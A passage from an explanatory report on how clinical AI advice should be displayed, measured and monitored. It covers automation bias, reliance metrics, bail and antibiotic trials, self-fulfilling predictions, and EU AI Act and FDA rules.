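where H is the share of real themes the person found, F is the share of false themes they accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A lower c means that the person needs less evidence. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. For someone who finds 70% of real themes and accepts 20% of false ones, a drop of 0.34 would raise these figures to about 81% and 31%. Evidence without a recommendation caused no significant change.

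This shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", isn't necessarily harmful. Their participants started with a very high threshold of about 1.16. If real and false themes are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the ideal threshold is zero, so the recommendations moved people in the right direction. On the ward, the two mistakes aren't equally bad, and the hospital should check whether the display moves doctors towards or away from the 24% threshold.

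### Words, percentages and counts

Words such as "low" and "medium" combine a probability with a judgement about how much it matters. When Mastrianni and colleagues showed emergency doctors possible displays, one doctor objected to "medium risk" because it left open the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" On the ward, a 10% chance of resistance could be called "low" because it is below 24%, or "high" because it is ten times the rate on another ward.

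A percentage is more precise and lets doctors apply their own thresholds, but "10% risk" might mean the chance that the patient has a resistant infection, that the drug will fail, or that the system is wrong. A count such as "Of 100 patients with charts like this one, about 10 have a resistant infection" specifies both the group and the event. Counts also make it easier to compare harms. The standard drug would leave those 10 patients without effective treatment, while the strong drug would give the other 90 a broader antibiotic than they need.

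None of the experiments in this section compared all three formats for the same advice, so the case for counts rests on their clarity. Very small risks may need a larger group, such as 1 in 2,000, and the display should use the same group size for every option so that doctors don't have to convert between them.

Even a clearly stated probability can mislead someone who counts the same evidence twice. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher says that people reading chest X-rays with an AI's help treated its assessment as independent of what they had seen themselves. They also gave the AI too little weight, and when the AI was uncertain, they did worse with its help than without it.

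Suppose a doctor learns that a patient was recently in another hospital and correctly raises the chance of resistance from 10% to 18%. The system has used the same fact and also displays 18%. If the doctor treats the system's figure as new evidence, they count the hospital stay twice, arrive at about 30%, and switch to the strong drug, even though the correct 18% is below the 24% threshold for switching. A display can help prevent this by listing the main facts its estimate includes.

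Colours are quicker to read than numbers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a colour signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

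Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines cases with correct and incorrect advice, so it doesn't show whether the cues also led physicians to reject good recommendations. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, the gain on the other three would be about 15 points. If they lowered scores by 5 points on the cases with correct advice, the gain on the others would be about 20. A hospital would need to know how the cues affect cases with correct advice, because most of its system's advice should be correct.

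The two cues may also have had opposite effects. A high benchmark score encourages doctors to rely on the advice, even though half of it was wrong in the trial, while a red light discourages them from relying on it in a particular case. The trial tested the cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and such errors may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes that language models make naturally and often share. If the checking models miss a shared mistake and show a green light, a doctor could be less likely to notice it.

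### When explanations help

An explanation helps someone detect an error when it contains a claim they can check against something the system didn't produce. One participant in Le and colleagues' experiment rejected a price because the model hadn't accounted for the age of a very old house. On the ward, a doctor can check the claim "no previous resistant infections" by asking the patient or looking for records from another hospital. The check also has to take less effort than solving the problem from the beginning, or a busy doctor will skip it.

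Explanations that nobody can check tend to persuade people whether or not the advice is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people followed AI advice more often when it came with explanations, even when some of them had random content. People may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Similarly, *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* cites a study of 301 people in which trust in language models rose with the length of their answers. In the paper's own tests of treatment plans, longer answers tended to be less safe.

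Evidence that looks accurate can also mislead people. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Evidence from a model usually has the same faults as its prediction, so showing both gives people little chance of noticing a mistake.

The same problem affects forecasts of each option's outcome. Jakubik and colleagues asked 121 people whether to lend money to 12 applicants. Participants followed wrong advice 62% of the time when they saw only a recommendation, and 71% of the time when they also saw the predicted profit or loss from each option. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14), and overall accuracy hardly changed because people also followed slightly more of the correct advice. Most of the increase came from cases with a predicted loss, which suggests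 that predicted losses can be especially persuasive.

Some explanations improve decisions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanation formats on radiologists and found that step-by-step reasoning worked better than a bare answer or a list of diagnoses. Radiologists can check each step against the image, whereas a lay person judging a loan has no comparable way to check a predicted profit.

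### Two versions of the infection advice

A poor display for the patient in the infection example might read:

> **Give the standard drug. Confidence: 99%.**
> Risk of resistance: low. Our advanced model analysed 46 clinical factors, including age, temperature and blood results, to select the best treatment for this patient.

A better one might read:

> **Suggested treatment: standard drug until the culture result arrives.**
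> Of 100 patients with similar charts, about 50 have no bacterial infection, 40 have an ordinary infection and 10 have a resistant one.
> The *standard drug* would not treat the 10 resistant infections effectively.
> The *strong drug* would treat them, but the other 90 patients would get a broader drug than they need.
> The strong drug is the better choice if the chance of resistance is above about 24 in 100.
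> **Recent travel needs checking** because the chart doesn't record it. If the patient has been in a region with many resistant bacteria, the chance of resistance is about 30 in 100, and the suggestion changes to the strong drug.
> The suggestion already takes into account age, temperature, blood results and previous cultures, as well as the harm to future patients because heavy use of the strong drug increases resistance.

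Both versions name a drug, because a flag alone would leave the doctor to weigh three treatments without help. The better version calls the drug a suggestion and describes the main alternative, so a doctor who disagrees can compare the two. If tests showed that doctors were usually right when they disagreed with the system, the hospital should remove the drug's name and keep the rest.

The 99% was removed because a doctor could take it as the chance that the drug will work. The counts replace both that figure and the word "low", and the 24% threshold shows how far the patient is from needing different treatment. The average utilities of 86 and 75.5 are left out because doctors can't check them at the bedside and because they could make wrong advice more persuasive, as the predicted profits and losses may have done in the lending experiment.

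The list of 46 factors was meant to impress. The shorter list shows doctors which facts they shouldn't count again, and the question about travel points them to a fact the system lacks that would change the treatment. The last line is a value judgement that some doctors may reject, especially for a very sick patient.

The better version appears as soon as the doctor opens the order. Its question about travel makes the doctor look for a possible error without committing to a drug, so doctors should be less likely to stubbornly reject good advice than if they had to choose a drug first. This version takes longer to read, and on a busy night some doctors will read only the first line. The hospital could put the question about travel directly below the suggested drug and let doctors open the other details when they need them.

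## Measuring whether the advice improves decisions

After a hospital chooses how to display the system's advice, it still has to find out whether doctors make better decisions with that display. In a hypothetical test, a doctor and the system each judge the same 100 cases, and the hospital later learns the right answers.

| Who was right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the doctor | 10 |
| Only the system | 20 |
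| Neither | 10 |

The doctor alone scores 70 and the system alone scores 80. If the doctor always sided with whichever of the two was right, which would be perfect reliance, the score would be 90. If the doctor instead accepts the system's view in 60% of disagreements, whether the system is right or wrong, the score is 76. That includes the 60 cases both got right, 12 of the 20 that only the system got right, and 4 of the 10 that only the doctor got right. This is better than the doctor's 70 alone, but worse than the 80 the doctor would score by always following the system.

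The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. A much better or much worse doctor could have the same agreement rate as this one. In the table, the doctor and the system are assumed to give the same wrong answer in the 10 cases where neither is right.

| Doctor | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
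| Accepts both kinds equally | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 88% | 76 |
| Accepts only right advice | 18 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 88% | 88 |
| Accepts wrong advice more readily | 8 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 88% | 68 |

The last doctor would be better off without the system. Looking only at the disagreements doesn't distinguish these doctors, because each switched in 18 of 30. Researchers call that share the switch fraction. For numerical advice such as a dose, they use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the recommended number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as measures of how much people rely on a system, and treats appropriate reliance as separate and harder to measure.

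Trust scores are an even less direct measure of whether advice improves decisions. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them by asking people about it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even with a perfect correlation, the answers would have predicted only how often people followed the AI, not whether their decisions improved.

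### Accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice

The scheme that Schemmer and colleagues introduced replaces the single rate with two. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which in plain words are:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

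The doctor who scored 76 has rates of 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%. The total is always 100% for someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often. A total above 100% means the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

A doctor using the system does better than the system alone only if they save more cases by resisting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. This doctor saves 4 and loses 8. If they accepted right advice at the same rate, they would have to resist more than 80% of the wrong advice to do better than the system.

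It is important to report both how often people switch to right advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because a change to the display can improve one rate and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations that listed features did, but less likely to resist wrong advice than no explanation did.

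When most advice is right, a display can raise overall appropriate reliance, which combines accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, just by making people agree more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised this combined figure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

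*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. The ratio is 1 for the doctor who scored 76, correctly showing that this doctor did not distinguish right advice from wrong. A doctor who accepted 10% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would have a ratio of 10 but a score below 72. According to the paper, wrong numerical advice can also be worth following if it is closer to the truth than the person's own estimate.

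All these measures require recording the person's answer before the advice appears. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so. People who have already chosen tend to keep their choice, so rates from such a test may not hold on a ward where the advice appears immediately. Novices were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the rates are a poor guide to what specialists would do.

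### Two sources of lost points

A doctor can accept too much or too little advice overall, or accept about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the resulting losses with three scores. R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the doctor's first answer and the advice. R_m is the best score possible for someone who accepts advice in the same share of disagreements as the real doctor. B is the real doctor's score. Then

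reliance loss = R − R_m,

discrimination loss = R_m − B.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the doctor's and the system's judgements could gain over using the better one alone. In the example, it is simpler to leave the losses in points.

The size of each loss depends on what the doctor could have known. Suppose 12 of the 30 disagreements concerned patients who had recently travelled. The doctor was right about 8 of these, and the system was right about 16 of the other 18. Someone who knew this pattern would side with the doctor on travellers and with the system on everyone else, and would score 60 + 8 + 16 = 84. The table uses three assumptions to analyse the doctor who scored 76.

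| What the case information reveals | Ideal share of disagreements accepted | Best score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who is right | 100% | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Recent travel | 60% | 84 | 0 | 8 |
| Exactly who is right | 67% | 90 | 2 | 12 |

The remedy also differs. If nothing in the chart indicates whether the doctor or the system is right, the hospital should tell the doctor to follow the system. If the patient's travel history indicates who is right, the doctor already accepts the right amount of advice and needs to learn when to reject it.

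In a real experiment, almost every case is unique, so nobody knows its true odds. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for R by treating every result as predictable, as in the last row of the table, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which tends to exaggerate discrimination loss, but they report that grouping led to the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve the results because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did accept more advice than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less wouldn't fix.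 In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together.

### Silent running and simulation

In silent running, the system makes recommendations for real patients, but nobody sees its advice. Doctors treat the patients as usual, and the cultures later identify the infections. The hospital can then count how often the system and the doctors disagreed, and who was right, in a table like the one for the 100 cases. It can also check the stated probabilities around the 24% threshold and find patients whose records arrive too late or incomplete. If the system is seldom right when it disagrees with the doctors, the hospital can stop there. But silent running doesn't show how doctors will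 react to the advice.

Simulation can test how doctors use the system without putting patients at risk. It is also the right setting for deliberately giving doctors wrong advice, as Festor and colleagues did in a simulated intensive-care ward. Measuring how often doctors resist wrong advice could take years on a real ward. If the system is wrong and the doctor's own judgment is right in 1% of cases, the hospital needs 10,000 patients to observe 100 such cases. But doctors may check the advice more carefully in a quiet simulation than on a busy ward.

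### Randomising the advice

In a trial, software can randomly select the patients for whom the doctor sees the recommendation. The same doctors then treat both groups, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But a doctor may apply what they learn from the advice on one patient to a later patient in the group without advice. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the benefit.

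Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. The number of independent patients that would provide as much information is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of patients, m is the number at each site, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between sites. With 20 hospitals, 100 patients at each and a ρ of 0.02, 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones. Gohil and colleagues randomised whole hospitals in their antibiotic trials, which suited a programme that also educated the staff.

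The trial should measure what matters to the people affected. For patients with infections, that includes death, intensive care and side effects, and for the ward's future patients it includes resistant infections. For defendants, it includes days in jail and lost jobs, though courts tend to count missed hearings. Strong and colleagues found that only 4 of 26 studies of treatment decisions judged the AI by patients' outcomes. One of the four, a randomised trial of a decision aid for asthma, measured both asthma attacks and the cost of care.

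Cost is one reason these trials are scarce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group, even when it randomises individual patients. Advice helps only when it changes what the doctor does. If it changes treatment for one patient in 20, deaths among those patients have to fall by 20 percentage points to lower the overall death rate by one point.

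### The Dane County bail trial

Courts can't observe how people kept in jail would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that a randomised trial can still measure how much advice changes the number of errors. They count it as an error to release a defendant without bail who then causes a problem, such as missing a court date, or to require cash bail from someone who would have caused no problem. The numbers in the table are invented.

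| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no problem | 600 | 590 |
| Released, then a problem | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have caused no problem if released. But cases were randomly assigned to come with advice, so the groups with and without it should contain about the same number of such people. With advice, the judge released 10 fewer of them per 1,000 cases, so 10 more must have received cash bail unnecessarily. Harmful releases fell by 20 per 1,000, so total errors fell by 10. If unnecessary bail is twice as bad as a harmful release, the advice has no net benefit.

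The calculation requires that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, but a judge who told defendants their scores might change their behaviour directly. The calculation also requires that advice in one case doesn't influence the judge in others, which the researchers tried to ensure by using only first arrests.

They applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The system, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors from a person's criminal history and age. It gives six-level scores for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit. The value judgements are in the formula, so another county could give the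 same person the same scores but a different recommendation.

The interim data cover 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the advice in 948 of them. Seeing the advice raised agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The system recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but judges imposed it in about 25% whether or not they saw the advice.

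Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. If the advice only ever moved judges towards agreeing with it, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, so it could have lowered the error rate by at most about 5.6 percentage points.

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm alone. When the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would have released the person, the researchers couldn't observe what would have happened after release, so they could only calculate a range for the algorithm's errors. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm would impose substantially more unnecessary bail than the judges. For violent crime, it would also make more errors overall. The judge alone was preferable to the algorithm alone if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35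 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

Llama 3, an open language model given the same inputs as the assessment, also recommended too much bail. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The comparison with the judge was also unequal, because the judge conducted the hearing and the model was given only a short list of facts.

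The results cover about 40% of the trial's cases. Cash bail also counts as correct for anyone who would have caused a problem if released, even if bail wouldn't have prevented it, since some defendants pay, go free and might miss court anyway. A trial could avoid defining a correct decision by comparing days in jail and crimes committed in the two groups.

### Trials with real outcomes in 2025 and 2026

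Gohil and colleagues' 2026 analysis of the antibiotic trials comes closest to what a hospital would want to know about the ward's system, because it covers real patients' treatment and transfers to intensive care. The trial with 101 physicians that accompanied the NOHARM test scored written plans and involved no patients.

A 2025 trial in Tianjin, China, gave an algorithm much more authority. Its patients had received blood stem-cell transplants, which can cause graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The algorithm, daGOAT, analysed laboratory data and prescribed a drug that suppresses the immune system, but physicians could veto the prescription. LaRocco and colleagues know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing.

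With a veto, the drug goes ahead unless a physician acts to stop it, so physicians who are unsure or busy may let through prescriptions they wouldn't have written. A low veto rate, like a high agreement rate, would therefore show that physicians accepted the prescriptions, not that the prescriptions were right.

The daGOAT team's plan for a later survey, *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, describes the trial as a proof of concept suggesting that physicians and patients can be receptive to such a system. The trial's design provides better evidence of acceptance than of benefit. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, describes the trial as an unmasked phase 2 study and lists no random allocation. Without a randomised comparison group, researchers can't tell how many patients would have avoided severe disease anyway.

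Syfrah (2026) lists a larger, phase 3 trial of the same drug as not yet recruiting. The 438 planned participants are all adults whom daGOAT rates at intermediate or high risk. The trial could show whether the drug works in the patients the algorithm selects. To learn whether the algorithm selects patients better than doctors do, the researchers would also have to compare its choices with doctors' choices.

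### Beating both the person and the machine

Many researchers set a higher standard than improving on the person alone. They look for complementarity, meaning that a person with AI does better than either would separately. In the 100-case example, that requires a score above 80.

Complementarity, where people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone, has been hard to reach. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI generally did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two. Those experiments predate current models, so the result describes older systems, but more recent reviews point the same way. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance but full complementarity was uncommon. In their own review, 121 of 140 studies reported positive results,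 but mostly this meant that people did better with AI than without it, or that users liked the system. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 couldn't have detected complementarity.

Better models make the standard harder to meet. Suppose a new system scores 95 on the 100 cases. The doctor and the system are both right in 68 cases, only the doctor is right in 2, only the system in 27, and neither in 3. Perfect reliance would add just 2 points to the system's score. A doctor who still accepted 60% of the advice in disagreements would score 85, which is 9 points more than with the old system but 10 points less than the new system alone.

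*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) sets out four objections to treating complementarity as the standard. First, it lacks a clear theoretical basis. Second, researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept the advice on today's patient. Third, it compares only accuracy, so a team that is right 40% of the time achieves complementarity if the person alone is right 30% of the time and the AI alone 35%. An average gain can also hide worse results for some groups of patients. Fourth, it ignores the size of the gain and the resources it requires, so a gain of half a percentage point counts the same as a gain of ten, even if it doubles the time each case takes.

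In reply, they keep complementarity but give it a smaller role. They argue that a patient or manager has good reason to accept a team's conclusion when the process behind it is reliable. One sign of reliability is a record of complementarity on similar cases. Others include stable performance after software updates and properly trained staff. They also recommend weighing any gain against the effort it takes.

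This answers the complaint about timing fairly well, since people judge most experts by their past record. It is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to install a system, because a list of signs doesn't show how much weight to give each one. The hospital could start by comparing the options it actually has. If a doctor has to make the final decision, the hospital can't use the system alone, and a rise from 70 to 76 is worth having if it costs little. The system's own score of 80 is still worth measuring because it shows how much good advice the doctors reject.

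### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, by Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol, makes the broader objection that people can trust a system as much as its accuracy warrants and still make a bad decision. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path, correctly saying that it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the system's accuracy about distance, but the hiker should have asked about safety instead.

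Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense only in "small-world" problems, where the options, possible results and goals are all known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options or what they want, and talking to the AI may change their goals, so there is no fixed standard for judging whether the advice was correct. Following advice is also only one way to handle uncertainty. A hiker in fog, for example, could wait for it to clear or turn back. They want AI to help people work out their goals, their options and how to decide, as well as help them choose.

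Guo and colleagues use decision theory to define trust calibration. Benk and Sokol argue that this definition assumes known utilities and a settled problem, so it works only after people have done the hard work of establishing both. They accept calibration as an aim for well-defined decisions and don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

The hiking example is weaker than it looks, because a designer could add shelter and injury to the utilities, and the system might then recommend the other path. The objection is strongest when nobody has thought of the missing consideration. The risk of that is small on the ward, where there are three drug options and a culture result to come, and the measures of reliance apply. The risk is much larger when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job. But that person still has to decide whether to believe the chatbot's answers about salaries or notice periods,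 so calibrated trust matters for part of the conversation.

Benk and Sokol would judge large-world decisions by the process, asking whether it reflected the person's goals and used a suitable strategy. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They don't provide a way to score the process, so developers have no figure to improve. Researchers could randomise whether people get the AI's help before a decision, have everyone list their options and goals, and ask them months later what they wish they had considered.

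## Monitoring, law and liability after release

A system that did well in a trial can become unreliable because the hospital changes. Among the ward's patients with an estimated 10% chance of resistance, a fifth were recent travellers, whose true rate was 30%, and the rest had a true rate of 5%. If the travellers' share rises to a half, the group's true rate becomes 17.5%. The chart doesn't record travel, so the system's estimate stays at 10%.

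Changes in practice can also make the estimates less accurate. Suppose doctors used to order a certain blood test only for patients who worried them, and the model learned to treat the order itself as a sign of higher risk. Once the hospital orders the test for everyone, the model will overstate the risk for healthy patients. A change in recording can make the model understate risk. For example, new software might leave "previous antibiotics" blank for patients transferred from elsewhere, and the model might treat the blank as "none".

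The developer may change the model too. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that medical systems built on generative AI can change through their underlying model, prompts, guardrails or interface. Many rely on another company's model, so a hospital may not learn of an update until the advice changes.

The hospital can catch some of these problems within a day by counting blank fields or comparing this week's stated risks with last year's. A change in the true rate of resistance takes longer to find because the hospital must wait for culture results. Among 100 patients given a 10% risk of a resistant infection, 17 or 18 such infections would be a fairly clear warning, because chance alone seldom produces that many.

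### What to log and how to read overrides

For each patient, the hospital needs a record that lets it reconstruct the decision later.

| What to log | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, time and model version | Standard drug, 14:05, version 3.2 | Shows whether an update changed the advice |
| Stated risk | 10% chance of resistance | Allows a calibration check |
| Decision | Strong drug | Shows whether the doctor followed the advice |
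| Reason for override | Recent travel | Points to missing information |
| Outcome | Culture result, side effects, recovery | Shows who was right, where anyone can know |

An override may mean that the advice was bad or that the doctor rejected good advice. Suppose the system recommends the standard drug for 2,000 patients, and doctors give 240 of them the strong drug instead. For 80 of these patients the doctor cited recent travel, and 28 (35%) turn out to have resistant infections. For the other 160 the doctor entered only "clinical judgement", and 14 (9%) turn out to have resistant infections. The strong drug is the better choice when the chance of resistance is above about 24%, so the doctors were right about the travellers, and the developer should add travel to the model. Among the other 160, resistance was no more common than the system had predicted, which suggests under-reliance on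 its advice.

Busy doctors who override the system's advice may click the first reason on the list, so the hospital should check some entries against the patient's chart. It should also review a random sample of accepted advice, because over-reliance never appears in an override log. A falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it.

### When treatment hides the risk

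Recalibration can do harm when the advice changes the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a second model on the ward predicts which patients will deteriorate, and the system recommends early treatment when the predicted risk is above 20%. Each year the model gives one group of 1,000 patients a risk of 30%. Doctors treat them, and only 10% deteriorate. The forecast now looks three times too high, so an analyst lowers it to 10%.

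| Year | Stated risk | Advice | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Treat | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | Don't treat | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Treat | 100 |

The cycle continues as long as the analyst recalibrates the model each year. On average, 200 patients a year deteriorate, twice as many as without recalibration. Partial compliance doesn't prevent the cycle. If doctors treated only 80% of the group, 14% would deteriorate, and recalibration would still push the stated risk below 20%.

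The analyst mistakenly checks a forecast of what happens without treatment against patients who were treated. A better model gives two risks, 30% without treatment and 10% with it, and the analyst checks each against the patients it describes. The 30% can therefore be checked only against untreated patients. If doctors left 200 patients untreated, they probably chose the ones who looked healthiest, and perhaps only 20% of them would deteriorate. Correcting for this requires the adjustment methods described earlier, which hidden confounders can still bias.

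Randomisation avoids that problem, but it can harm patients. If the hospital withheld treatment from 50 of the 1,000 patients at random, about 15 of them would deteriorate instead of 5, and the estimate would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Withholding treatment is hard to justify when doctors already know that it works. It is easier to justify near the 20% threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment are close to equal. The hospital could also randomise whether doctors see the advice and let them decide on the treatment.

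Comparing sites is less intrusive. Suppose a similar hospital doesn't use the system and rarely treats such patients early, and the share who deteriorate there falls from 30% to 24% over a year. The untreated risk on the ward has probably also fallen to about 24%, and the system should keep recommending treatment. This assumes that the same changes affected both hospitals. Introducing the system at several hospitals in random order would strengthen the comparison, though it ends once they all have the system.

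The ward's original system largely avoids the feedback problem because a drug given today can't change which infection the patient arrived with. When developers have a choice, they can make monitoring easier by having the system predict something its advice doesn't change.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that bad advice can make a forecast look right. In the paper's hypothetical case, a hospital cuts back on palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer by reserving it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

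Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow group and 40 in the fast group survived six months. Under the new policy, 60 in the slow group still survive, but only 20 in the fast group do. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, so its area under the ROC curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the area under the curve would conclude that the model had improved, although 20 more patients had died within six months.

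The reverse happens with the deterioration model. Suppose patients outside the high-risk group have a 10% risk and need no treatment. Once treatment lowers the high-risk group's rate to 10% as well, the model ranks patients no better than chance. A hospital might therefore withdraw it, even though its advice prevents 200 cases of deterioration a year.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the model adds one yes-or-no fact about the patient. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions also appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. They call such a model useless for decisions, which slightly overstates the point, because a model that led doctors to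 stop an ineffective treatment would spare patients the side effects while leaving survival unchanged. But they are right that accuracy after release is a poor measure of benefit. A hospital should instead compare patients' outcomes with those under the old policy, preferably in a trial.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in medicine, hiring and education. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. Other articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping and transparency. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), human oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that remain despite these other requirements. Oversight must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

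The EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to supply a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and mentions systems that give recommendations in particular.

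Awareness is a weak safeguard, since training in AI didn't fully protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial from ChatGPT's errors. This part of Article 14 also doesn't mention under-reliance, so a hospital could satisfy it with a system whose good advice doctors routinely ignore. A developer could provide stronger evidence by measuring how often users accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

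These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The ward's system would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device. The amendment also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

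The amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it. Developers of high-risk systems must still have a plan for monitoring them after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for these plans, but must publish guidance with a template by September 2027.

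### The FDA's guidance on decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category. The agency revised its interpretation of the law in January 2026. Two of its officials explained the new guidance in a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

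1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that doctors normally discuss, such as symptoms and certain test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

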